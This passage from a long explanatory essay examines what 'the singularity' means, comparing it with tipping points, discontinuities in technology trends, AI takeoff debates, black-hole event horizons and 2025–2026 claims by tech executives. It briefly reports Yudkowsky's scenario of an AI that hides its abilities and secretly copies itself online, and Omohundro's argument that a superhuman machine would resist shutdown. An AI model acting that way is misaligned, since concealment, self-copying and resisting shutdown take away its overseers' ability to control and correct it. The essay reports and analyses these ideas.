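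Kopp and colleagues recommend that researchers state separately whether a change is abrupt, whether it is irreversible and whether feedback drives it. For the public, they prefer a phrase such as "potential surprises". The 1.5 °C limit is a political target rather than a physical threshold, and they fear that people who have heard of "the 1.5 °C tipping point" will trust scientists less when the world passes it and nothing sudden happens.

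Lenton replied in an email to Grist that the critics had misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to clarify the term. He added that tipping points are real and well established in both the climate and society, and that readers of the paper might wrongly conclude that they don't exist. But the critics mainly object to the term, which could be vague even if tipping points exist. A definition that researchers could use to decide which cases to leave out would answer that objection better.

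Several groups have been trying to supply one. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) points out that the fold is only one of several mathematical structures that can produce the same behaviour. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) brings together how different disciplines use the idea. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) offers questions for judging whether a supposed tipping point is real, measurable and steerable, "and for whom".

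Börner and Dijkstra come closest to offering a test. They define a tipping *event*, rather than a tipping point, as a lasting, disproportionate change driven by a self-amplifying feedback. To check for one, researchers fit a simple model in which the system responds in proportion to the pressure on it. The system has tipped if that model works before the change but keeps failing afterwards, a refitted version works again, and a known feedback explains the gap. Börner and Dijkstra tried this on simulations of the Atlantic circulation. With moderate emissions, the fitted model roughly followed the current as it weakened and recovered. With high emissions, the same model underestimated the weakening by more than 5 million cubic metres of water per second, and other work had already identified the feedback responsible, which involves salt transport.

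By this standard, nobody can confirm a tipping event until the system has spent at least as long in its new regime as it took to get there, so a singularity that never settled down would not qualify. Börner and Dijkstra leave open how their definition applies to systems that adapt, such as societies and their technology, but it would have to cover those systems to replace the term "singularity".

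## How does it differ from a discontinuity?

Börner and Dijkstra look for tipping by fitting a trend and checking whether it later stops holding. People who study the history of technology look for discontinuities in much the same way, although mathematicians use "discontinuity" only for a break in a curve.

### Three shapes of curve

A *jump* is a break of this kind. A bank balance jumps when wages arrive, going from 200 pounds to 2,200 without passing through the amounts in between. A *change of slope* is a corner in an unbroken curve. If one tap is filling a bath and someone opens a second, the water level doesn't jump, but it starts rising twice as fast. A *steep rise* has neither a break nor a corner. However fast it becomes, its speed builds up gradually, like that of a train leaving a station.

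A steep rise can easily look like a jump to someone who measures it rarely. Suppose that an old technology produces 90 units in 1980 and one more unit each year after that. A new technology doubles its output every year, but from such a tiny start that it reaches one unit only in 2000. Someone who adds up the two once a decade gets 90 in 1980, 100 in 1990, 111 in 2000 and 1,144 in 2010. The last figure looks like a jump. The yearly figures look quite different:

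| Year | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 111 | 113 | 116 | 121 | 130 | 147 | 180 | 245 | 374 | 631 | 1,144 |
| Gain | | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 33 | 65 | 129 | 257 | 513 |

From 2002 on, every gain is one less than twice the gain before it, so no single year is out of line.

An unbroken curve can always pass through a finite number of points, so measurements alone, however frequent, can't prove that a jump in the mathematical sense has happened. People who study technology therefore need a definition that compares each step with the trend before it.

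### Ten jumps in the history of technology

The research group AI Impacts devised a measure of discontinuity because it wanted to know how likely AI is to leap ahead of its trend. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a discontinuity by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that has been growing by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, until an invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of earlier progress, but only five years have passed, so this is a 95-year discontinuity.

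This method gives a discontinuity of about 970 years for 2010 when applied to the once-a-decade figures above. With the yearly figures, it gives none larger than 27 years, even if one keeps fitting a straight line from 1980.

The researchers called a discontinuity *large* if it was worth at least a hundred years of progress, and *robust* if they judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. They studied 38 trends across 21 cases. Ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity in at least one trend, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain ones. Large, robust discontinuities appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, but the researchers had deliberately looked where they expected jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower.

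Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as effective as the same weight of TNT to about twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as effective. AI Impacts counts this as roughly 7,000 years of progress in one step, but the number depends heavily on the trend assumed. On Grace's rounded figures, explosive power doubled twice in a thousand years and then eleven more times at once, which is between five and six thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Assuming instead that power grows by a fixed amount each century gives about three million years.

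The size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on the choice of measure, as the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, shows. Until then the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. For a message of 140 characters, AI Impacts calculates a discontinuity of 2,085 years. But the cable needed 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also stopped working after about a month.

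One of the ten events involves something very like a singularity. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship by the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with a linear or exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships, it was about 400 years early. But Grace noticed that the size of warships had been growing more like a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. On that trend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, and the warships show no discontinuities. Grace writes of an "apparently impending ship size singularity", but not much seems to have happened afterwards, and by many measures it took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

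A curve can approach a finite-time singularity without any jumps. Someone who expects exponential growth will keep finding discontinuities in such a curve, because each new point lies further above the forecast.

Jumps and changes of slope often occur together. In 1987, a new ceramic conducted electricity without resistance at a temperature about 60 degrees higher than any previously known material. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, so AI Impacts counts this as a 140-year discontinuity. Afterwards the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

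### How sudden is a takeoff?

People debating AI mostly argue about discontinuity using the term "takeoff", which means the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff is called *hard* if it is fast and *soft* if it is slow. AI Impacts cites Bostrom's scale, on which a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

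These lengths of time don't specify the shape of the curve. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* lists speed and continuity as separate factors. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but continuous, with each point only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away. The comparison describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, without any jump.

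The best-known argument on the subject took place online in 2008, and Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects it. Yudkowsky expected a sudden, local event in which one project's system learns to improve itself and leaves the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected a gradual and widespread one. In his view, progress comes from many small improvements that firms copy and sell to each other, so no single team gets far ahead of the whole economy. But he did not expect growth to stay as it is, and his own reconstruction of world output already contains two sharp changes of slope, between the eras of hunting, farming and industry.

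Yudkowsky later described one version of his scenario in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his comments on an essay by Christiano and their conversation afterwards. A company sets an AI system to redesign itself, and the new version is better at doing so. Excited, the company gives it ten times as much computing power. The next version works out that it should hide its abilities from people, secretly builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, and keeps improving until it is superintelligent. He stresses that this is only one possible path. He mainly expects the world economy to keep growing by about 5 per cent a year until everyone dies in a matter of seconds.

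He does not claim that any physical quantity jumps. In his view, people can always find some part of the process that was continuous, but its effects on them may still be abrupt. He gives the example of the first nuclear reactor. An hour before it could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could. The outcome depends on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. At 0.999, a thousand neutrons die out within ten thousand generations, while at 1.001 they become about 22 million. The number of neutrons changes smoothly in both cases, and someone could adjust the reactor smoothly from one to the other.

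Yudkowsky also has a reason besides self-improvement to expect a discontinuity. In a passage reproduced in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he argues that human intelligence was itself a discontinuity, although no one had redesigned a brain. Chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of human DNA, which suggests to him that general intelligence may work like a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added".

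### Christiano's test

Christiano took up Hanson's side of the argument, that the change would be gradual, and gave it a testable definition. In a slow takeoff, world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. So even in a "slow" takeoff, world output would grow faster than it ever has.

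Christiano's main reason is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse but still very useful. A company that could fund a system capable of taking over the world could probably have raised half as much money six months earlier, built a less powerful system that still transformed the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. He dismisses the comparison with chimpanzees because developers aim for usefulness, which evolution was not selecting for, so it should grow more steadily in machines than it did in apes.

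Yudkowsky replies that a design with 95 per cent of the right ideas may have almost none of the effect. He points out that nobody built a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also doubts that earlier systems could double world output even if they were capable enough, because laws and bureaucracy would hold them back. His examples show that an almost complete design can be almost useless, but not that AI will be like this, and Christiano's argument about profits gives some reason to think it won't. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds none of the arguments for a large jump in AI convincing, though it considers the question open.

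A takeoff can also count as fast under this test even when AI itself has progressed without a break. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* illustrates this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose that everything else produces 110 units in 2000 and gains one unit a year, while the AI part produces one unit in 2000 and grows tenfold every year, as it always has. Total output is 111 in 2000, 121 in 2001, 212 in 2002 and 1,113 in 2003. It more than doubles in the last year, before any four-year doubling is complete, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

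### A slow takeoff that ends in a singularity

Christiano expects both a slow takeoff and an intelligence explosion, and he does not dispute the central thesis of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's paper on how much an intelligence gains by improving itself. The two expectations are compatible because a feedback loop can start weakly. Christiano says that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is excellent at it, and that there will be time for the effects to show up in the economy.

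Hyperbolic growth illustrates this. Suppose world output follows the equation with e = 1, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. Starting from today's growth rate, output becomes infinite in about 36 years. It doubles between eight and four years before that date, and its first doubling within a single year runs from two years to one year before that date. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, yet it ends in a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

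The same is true for any e above zero and up to 2, if growth starts slowly enough. If e is greater than 2, growth speeds up so sharply near the end that the first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete. Christiano's definition therefore limits how abruptly growth may accelerate, but not how far it may go.

Yudkowsky objects that Christiano underestimates thresholds, and that AI might be mediocre at improving itself for only a month or an hour. But here they disagree about how long one stage lasts. If the same superhuman minds appeared by the same mechanism, both would call it an intelligence explosion, whether or not a four-year doubling came first.

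### Chaisson's unbroken curve

The physicist Eric Chaisson denies that there would be a break even if superintelligence arrived. His evidence, as Eden reports it, is energy rate density, the energy that flows through each unit of a system's mass in a given time. As a measure of progress, it puts very different things in a plausible order. The Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, and a resting person gives off more than one. Chaisson traces the quantity upwards through galaxies, living things, societies and machines such as aeroplanes. He sees no reason to think that, on a cosmic scale, a step to minds beyond ours would matter more than earlier steps.

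Chaisson's curve covers billions of years, so on its graph all of recorded history is narrower than the line. A change that took one afternoon would look as abrupt or as smooth there as an equally large change that took ten thousand years. The curve is good evidence that complex systems have appeared one after another for a very long time, but it can't show whether people living through the next step would experience it as gradual.

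Eden's formula for a singularity includes a discontinuity, which he locates in human understanding. Small advantages in solving problems and working together were enough to put humans far beyond the other apes, and he argues that people could no more foresee or follow the affairs of superintelligent minds than other apes can foresee or follow ours. He and Chaisson can both be right, because the flow of energy through civilisation could rise without interruption even if people no longer understood what the energy was for.

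Eden also suggests that a graph of average IQ might show a radical discontinuity, because IQ tests become meaningless for minds so far above the human range. A break in the graph for that reason would reflect the limits of the test rather than a jump in intelligence, just as a thermometer's reading stops at the top of its scale while the temperature keeps rising steadily. A loss of understanding could also be gradual, as it would be if forecasters got 80 per cent of their questions right one year, 75 the next and 70 the year after. Eden needs a further argument to show that understanding would fail suddenly.

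### What do the current figures show?

These distinctions can be applied to AI progress so far. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, combines the results of many tests of AI systems into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores below are from its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*, and the last column is simple arithmetic.

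| Model | Date | Score | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Astra's score was not a jump. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, puts the rate of improvement since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Extending that trend from GPT-5's score gives about 165 at the time of Astra's release, so Astra was less than two months ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' smallest category of discontinuity begins at ten years ahead.

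There is good evidence that the slope changed. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about 8 before. If the older rate had continued from GPT-4, the best score would now be about 153. Astra's score is 14 points higher, a gap of less than two years' progress at the old rate. The change may have been gradual, since a curve that steepens gradually also has a lower average slope before any chosen date than after it.

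The last column of the table uses only four models, so the continued acceleration it seems to show depends on which ones happen to begin and end each period. Epoch's two estimates use many more models and suggest a steady rise at the new rate, with 15 points a year in data to the end of 2025 and 14 in data to September 2026. A steady rise in points might be exponential growth on some other scale, as it is with chess ratings. But stretching the scale smoothly cannot create a jump, so the finding that there has been none does not depend on Epoch's choice of units.

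None of this can settle whether a singularity is under way, because a singularity does not require progress to follow a curve of any particular shape. Nuclear weapons were a jump equal to thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, but only in one property of one kind of weapon, and they left human minds the most intelligent on Earth. In Sandberg's linear takeover, machines surpass everybody without any jump, corner or acceleration. Only the takeover is a singularity in Vinge's sense, which includes both a cause (minds greater than human ones) and a scale (human affairs as a whole). The term "discontinuity" specifies neither, but a claim of a discontinuity is usually easier to check than a claim of a singularity, because whoever makes it must name the quantity, the earlier trend and the size of the jump.

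## How does it differ from an event horizon?

According to general relativity, a black hole has a singularity inside it and an event horizon around it. Writers on technology often confuse the two. Of the terms on Hamilton's list, "event horizon" is the closest to Vinge's own comparison with a black hole. People can check a claimed discontinuity against records, but no record can reach them from behind an event horizon.

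### What physicists mean

The physicist Wolfgang Rindler coined the term "event horizon" for the study of the universe as a whole, not for black holes. *Visual Horizons in World Models* (Rindler, 1956) defines a horizon as "a frontier between things observable and things unobservable" and distinguishes two kinds. A *particle horizon* separates the things an observer could have seen by now from those whose light has not yet had time to arrive. An *event horizon* separates the events an observer can eventually see from those the observer will never see. In a universe that expands fast enough, the light a distant galaxy sends out today may never reach us, even though we still receive light it sent long ago.

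An event horizon in this sense always belongs to a particular observer, as *The Cosmic Horizon* (2007) explains in restating Rindler's definition. *Cosmological apparent and trapping horizons* (2011) adds that observers in different parts of an expanding universe have event horizons in different places, which is not true of a simple black hole. An observer can even create a horizon by accelerating. In *The Rindler Horizon*, Egan describes a spaceship that accelerates for ever, so that a flash of light from far enough behind never catches it. At an acceleration equal to gravity on Earth, that distance is about one light-year. If the crew switch off the engine, the light can catch up and the horizon no longer exists.

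The horizon of a black hole that does not rotate has the radius

R = 2GM/c²,

where G is the constant in Newton's law of gravity, M is the mass and c is the speed of light. For the Sun's mass, this gives just under 3 kilometres, whereas the Sun's actual radius is about 700,000 kilometres. Newton's physics gives the same formula for the distance at which a projectile would need the speed of light to escape. But in Newton's physics a rocket could still climb away slowly by keeping its engine running. In general relativity nothing can get out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes the horizon as the surface formed by "the points of no return".

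Suppose an astronaut falls towards a black hole and sends a flash of light at every tick of her watch. A distant observer sees the flashes arrive further and further apart, redder and fainter, and never receives the one she sends as she crosses the horizon. To the astronaut, her watch ticks as usual, and she sees nothing that marks the horizon.

The difference in gravity between her head and her feet could still hurt her. At the horizon, this difference shrinks with the square of the black hole's mass. Across two metres, it is about two billion times Earth's gravity for a black hole with the Sun's mass, but about two billionths of Earth's gravity for one with the mass of a billion Suns. A blog post, *The event horizon is near*, says that a black hole rips apart anyone who gets near its horizon, but that is true only of small black holes. After crossing the horizon of the billion-Sun black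 hole, the astronaut reaches the singularity in at most a little over four hours, whatever she does with her engines.

Someone falling into a black hole cannot measure where the event horizon is, because its position depends on the future. Suppose a shell of matter is about to fall into a black hole, and each has the mass of the Sun. A flash of light starts just outside the black hole's 3-kilometre radius and moves slowly outwards. The shell then passes the light, the black hole's radius doubles to 6 kilometres, and the light is trapped. The light started inside the event horizon, although nothing at that place and time could have revealed this. *Causal structures in cosmology* (2016) makes the same point about event horizons in general, which depend on an observer's whole future and on the structure of all spacetime.

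The singularity is where general relativity breaks down. In the usual picture, density and the curvature of spacetime grow without limit there, though physicists still disagree about how to define a singularity. The most widely accepted definition involves paths that end, meaning that a falling particle's history stops after a finite time and the theory offers no way to continue it. Many physicists conclude that the theory, in the encyclopedia's phrase, "is predicting its own demise", while others think singularities may be real.

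The astrophysicist Piet Hut belongs to the first group. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, Hut (2017) compares the black hole with an early model of the atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the Sun. That model implied that the electrons would crash almost at once into the nucleus, where the attraction would be infinite. Instead of concluding that atoms contain singularities, physicists spent the next few decades working out quantum theory, in which the electrons do not crash. Hut thinks a singularity is only a hint that new knowledge is near.

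### Three ideas from one black hole

Writers on technology use black holes to express three ideas: a boundary that nobody can see past, a point of no return, and a place where the best theory fails. The first two describe the event horizon, and the third describes the singularity. Outside black holes, each can occur without the others. A ship that sails over the horizon is out of sight but can come back. A man who steps off a roof can't go back, but onlookers can see him and predict what will happen. Newton's theory, the best available in the nineteenth century, gave slightly wrong predictions for Mercury's orbit, even though astronomers could observe the planet repeatedly.

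Vinge's main idea is that theory fails. In 1983 he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, where the singularity is. *Technological Singularity*, a magazine version of his 1993 lecture, describes a point where "our old models must be discarded". But he also called the transition impenetrable and wrote of an opaque wall, and both descriptions suggest something nobody can see past.

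Eden uses all three ideas. He compares superintelligence to the singularity, because measures such as IQ would become meaningless for it, as density does at the singularity. He then compares its arrival to the event horizon, because people could not see past it, and calls the horizon a point of no return. He therefore places superintelligence at both the centre and the edge of the black hole. He also says the term seems to come from black holes rather than mathematics, which fits Vinge's column but probably not Ulam's sentence.

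Other sources place the singularity at the event horizon. A description of Vinge's lecture in ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* mentions "the singularity at the edge of a black hole". *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay from 2026, correctly explains that a singularity is where the equations stop making sense, but then treats it as the limit of what anyone can observe and later calls it "that point of no return". The point of no return is the event horizon. Around a black hole of a billion solar masses, it is a sphere about as wide as the orbit of Uranus, and the equations still make sense there.

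In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Sergiu Klainerman (2026), a mathematician who has worked for years on the stability of black holes, distinguishes the event horizon, as the point of no return, from the singularity, as the end of the descent. For him, crossing the horizon would mean achieving an AI system that can keep improving itself without human help. Fortune (2025) similarly explains a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "we are past the event horizon".

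Klainerman doubts that AI has got that far. Existing systems can improve parts of their own machinery, but he does not think this shows that the process can sustain itself. He compares it to attempts to make life from simple chemicals. Chemists have produced many of a cell's components but have never got them to keep one another going. His threshold is close to the tipping point of an intelligence explosion, but he adds that nobody could reverse the process.

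Vinge's main idea, though, is that people's models of the future will fail, and for that the singularity is a better comparison than the horizon. The horizon stops outsiders from observing what happens inside, but they can still predict it, as with the astronaut's four hours. General relativity works as well just inside the horizon of a large black hole as just outside, so an astronomer who will never receive another signal from her can still calculate what will happen to her. The calculation fails only at the singularity. Yudkowsky's "event horizon" is therefore a poor name for a school that believes the future is unpredictable, although his summary of its argument is fair.

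### Can people predict minds more intelligent than their own?

Vinge argues that if superhuman minds make the important decisions, predicting history would mean predicting those decisions, which would take a forecaster about as intelligent as they are. Anyone less intelligent would be like an animal that lives among the results of human plans without knowing what the plans are.

The best-known reply is a chess example Yudkowsky gave in 2008 to show that the argument overlooks predictable outcomes. Someone playing against a chess master can't predict her moves but can predict that she will win. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1,400 points below a master can expect to score about one point in 3,000 games, so he can be surer of the result than of almost any move in the game.

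Sometimes greater ability makes even the moves easier to predict. If a master can checkmate on her next move, she almost certainly will, while a beginner may miss it and play anything.

But the reply works only if the forecaster knows what the master wants. If the master has secretly decided to lose to encourage a pupil, the prediction fails even if the forecaster has judged her skill accurately. Chess also has only three possible results, all known in advance. The same reasoning shows only that a superhuman mind with unknown aims will probably get what it wants, which rules out hardly any future.

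Some predictions don't require knowing exactly what a mind wants. No mind can send a signal faster than light, for example. Some researchers also argue that very different minds would share certain aims. Eden mentions the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's suggestion that self-preservation may be a basic drive, but notes that the argument depends on several assumptions. A forecaster who accepts the argument can expect a superhuman machine to resist being switched off, without knowing how. How predictable a machine is therefore depends partly on its aims, and one that does what its makers ask is easier to predict.

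Vinge's critics had raised similar doubts ten years earlier. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, describes gathering comments on the idea from 13 people and a reply from Vinge, followed by a two-week public discussion on the Extropians' mailing list in September 1998. Selected posts from that discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) begin with Hal Finney asking whether people could understand posthumans. Finney suggested that people might predict some of what posthumans do, as ants can with humans. For instance, ants that return to the same kitchen every summer find crumbs there without understanding what breakfast is.

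In another exchange, a participant wrote that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson replied in *Re: The Singularity* that there was "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. In the 1998 discussion, Hanson said Vinge had mostly convinced him that he did not mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge "for some reason" still liked to use the word. Vinge had fallen back on his milder claim that progress would become less understandable.

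Yudkowsky's reply does not refute the milder claim, because someone may know that a master will win and still not understand how. But that claim is about degree. If understanding declines gradually as minds become more capable, no particular point corresponds to an event horizon.

### Do Kurzweil's dates refute Vinge?

Kurzweil's forecasts seem to contradict the stronger claim. He expects that merging with AI will multiply people's effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). In 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86 per cent, though some independent estimates are much lower.

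Vinge believed that forecasts could work until superhuman minds arrived, and he himself forecast when they would arrive. Even a perfect record for Kurzweil before then would be no evidence of how well anyone can forecast afterwards.

Kurzweil's forecast of a billionfold increase in intelligence by 2045 is a better test. That increase is about thirty doublings. If they all came after 2029, his date for human-level AI, intelligence would have to double about every six and a half months, and minds at or above the human level would do much of the work of increasing it. If this happened on schedule, the claim that the future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable would be false. Vinge's milder claim could still be true, because predicting how much intelligence there will be doesn't tell us what anyone will do with it.

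Fortune (2026) obscures this disagreement by describing Kurzweil's singularity as a break after which technological progress becomes impossible to predict, a view much closer to Vinge's than to Kurzweil's.

### A horizon that moves

A prediction horizon, the point beyond which forecasting fails, usually moves, like the horizon at sea. A sailor whose eyes are 2 metres above the water can see about 5 kilometres, and one who climbs to 30 metres can see about 20. The horizon also moves forward as the ship does. Similarly, if useful weather forecasts reach ten days ahead, tomorrow's will reach a date one day later than today's, and better computers may extend the range to eleven days.

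Unlike the limit on what a forecaster can predict, a black hole's horizon stops an astronomer from seeing past it even with a better telescope. *The event horizon is near* proposes calling Kurzweil's singularity an event horizon, partly because the horizon always appears to be further down to someone falling in. That is a good image for a forecaster's limit, but an astronaut falling into a black hole still crosses the real horizon at a definite moment.

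The usual prediction horizon is more like Rindler's particle horizon than an event horizon. A particle horizon takes in more of the universe as time passes, because more light has had time to arrive. Things beyond it now may therefore come into view later, as may much of what forecasters cannot foresee today.

Vinge ties his wall to an event, so its date stays fixed as the forecaster approaches it. Suppose superhuman minds arrive in 2045 and forecasting fails from then on. A good forecaster could see twenty years ahead in 2025, ten in 2035 and only one in 2044. If the limit came from ordinary ignorance, the same forecaster might see about ten years ahead in all three years. Records of long-range forecasts could therefore provide some evidence of an approaching wall, if successful predictions reached less and less far ahead and kept stopping near the same date. If they continued to reach equally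 far ahead, that would suggest any such wall was still beyond their range.

How well someone can predict events after a technological singularity depends on their intelligence. A superhuman mind, or a person with an enhanced brain, might foresee events that the rest of us could not, but no amount of intelligence would let an astronomer outside a black hole receive a signal from inside it.

### Crossing without noticing

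In 2026 Bostrom used an event horizon to make a different point, that it may be impossible to know exactly when we have crossed into the singularity. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports his remarks, which he made to Business Insider. He said that someone who falls into a black hole will at some point "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, though everything still seems the same as before.

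This is accurate for a large black hole, and it rebuts the argument that there can't have been a singularity because life seems normal. If life would seem normal for a while on either side of the threshold, its normality isn't evidence that we have or haven't crossed.

The comparison to an event horizon fits a point of no return much better than it fits Vinge's singularity, in which human rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye". If "singularity" means a visible break, then an ordinary day, when people go to work and their plans turn out roughly as expected, is good evidence that it has not happened yet.

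A threshold that nobody can notice may still be useful if it can be found another way. The astronaut can calculate when she will cross the horizon if she knows the black hole's mass, which astronomers can work out from the orbits of nearby stars. The calculation assumes that nothing heavy falls in afterwards, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the presence of an event horizon "a strictly unverifiable hypothesis". Astronomers still use the idea successfully. In 2019 and 2022 they published images of two black holes, each with a dark centre that fits the shadow general relativity predicts.

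Nobody has a formula like 2GM/c² for a threshold in society, but people may be able to date one afterwards. In December 2008, the committee of economists that dates American recessions announced that one had begun in December 2007. Most people had noticed nothing special that month, but the date is useful because the committee bases it on records of jobs, income and production.

Anyone who claims that we have passed a point of no return should be able to name an action that would once have reversed the process and explain why it would no longer work. The scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week, thinks we have not passed such a point, because we can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to". Showing that companies don't want to would not refute him, since an astronaut who could leave but chooses to stay has not crossed an event horizon.

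A claim that we have passed the point of no return is also partly a forecast, as it is with a black hole. Even if nobody can switch the machines off today, someone may find a way next year. The claim is true only if no later law, invention or disaster makes a return possible, and no measurement made today could establish that.

### When is "event horizon" the better term?

"Event horizon" is more exact than "singularity" for a threshold that people can cross only once, perhaps without noticing, and well before the most extreme changes. It also differs from a tipping point, which can be reversible. The Greenland ice sheet, for example, could return after melting if the climate became cold enough, but nothing can return from beyond a true event horizon. Few thresholds in human affairs are that irreversible, although the extinction of a species comes close.

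"Event horizon" is a poor term for three of the claims people make about a singularity. It does not imply that theories fail, because general relativity still works at the horizon of a large black hole. It does not imply acceleration, because a horizon is a boundary, not a rate of change. It also does not distinguish between Vinge's two futures. In one, society becomes so dependent on powerful but mindless computers that it can never again live without them. In the other, superhuman minds take control and never give it back. Both involve a point of no return, but only the second is Vinge's singularity.

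## What do people mean who say the singularity has begun?

Between June 2025 and November 2026, several heads of technology companies said that the singularity had begun or was about to. Few explained what they meant, so listeners have to work it out from their other statements at the time.

### Musk and Altman

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was among the earliest to say that the singularity has begun. Marcus writes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that Musk "more or less" made the claim in 2025 and had said similar things as early as 2017.

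Altman made his first declaration in June 2025, in his essay "The Gentle Singularity". The Indian Express quotes him as writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and he added that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. In a more careful passage that gets less attention, he claimed only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", as Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained*, and said this was different from an AI system updating its own code entirely by itself. He seems to have meant that an intelligence explosion was in its first stage, with people still doing much of the work.

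He can't have meant that the future had become unknowable, because the essay also made dated forecasts. One was that AI would produce new scientific insights by 2026. That forecast has held up well. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable 5 helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for decades.

Musk said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity", according to *Welcome to the singularity*, a *Fortune* overview (Kahn, 2026). On 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. Neither remark shows which sense of the term he meant.

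Altman made his better-known declaration three days later, on the podcast "Relentless". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "We're now, like, in the singularity". He said he had been waiting for this all his life and expected it to be "hugely positive". ABC News described this as a claim that AI had reached the point where it can improve itself, but none of the words it quotes mention self-improvement. The Indian Express reports that he described AI as advancing along an exponential curve, with no single identifiable tipping point.

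This is closest to accelerating change, the sense that Yudkowsky attributed to Kurzweil. But an exponential curve has no special moment, so Altman would need to name a level on it that counts as the singularity, and he doesn't. Fortune notes that any new capability could therefore count as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

In the same conversation, Altman called the present a decisive period in which "the curve can go one way or another", as it could when OpenAI started. This idea is closer to Maxwell's singular points, where small causes have enormous effects, than to a smooth exponential.

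### Hassabis in the foothills

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used a more cautious phrase, "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam dates it to 20 May 2026, after Google's annual developer conference, and says Hassabis described current progress in AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Kahn places the remark on a Stanford University podcast, so Hassabis may have said it more than once. He repeated it in writing that July. Business Standard reports that he compared the arrival of human-level AI to the discovery of fire or electricity, and estimated its impact at "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed".

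Ten times as much change at ten times the rate would take as long as the Industrial Revolution did, so Hassabis presumably means that it would take a tenth of the time, which would make change a hundred times as fast. Either way, he is comparing the singularity with an earlier transformation of the economy, which makes it a phase transition in Sandberg's sense. On this view, it would be the latest and by far the largest in a series of such transformations.

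Marcus considers Hassabis's term "foothills" safer than what Altman and Musk said. It is safer partly because it is harder to test, since the term does not specify how soon the singularity will come and Hassabis does not say.

### Stripe's first of January

Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, are the only ones to have given an exact date. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, recorded at the company's conference in April 2026, Patrick Collison says they opened the event the day before "by proclaiming it, acknowledging it to be day 119 of the singularity", which makes 1 January 2026 day 1.

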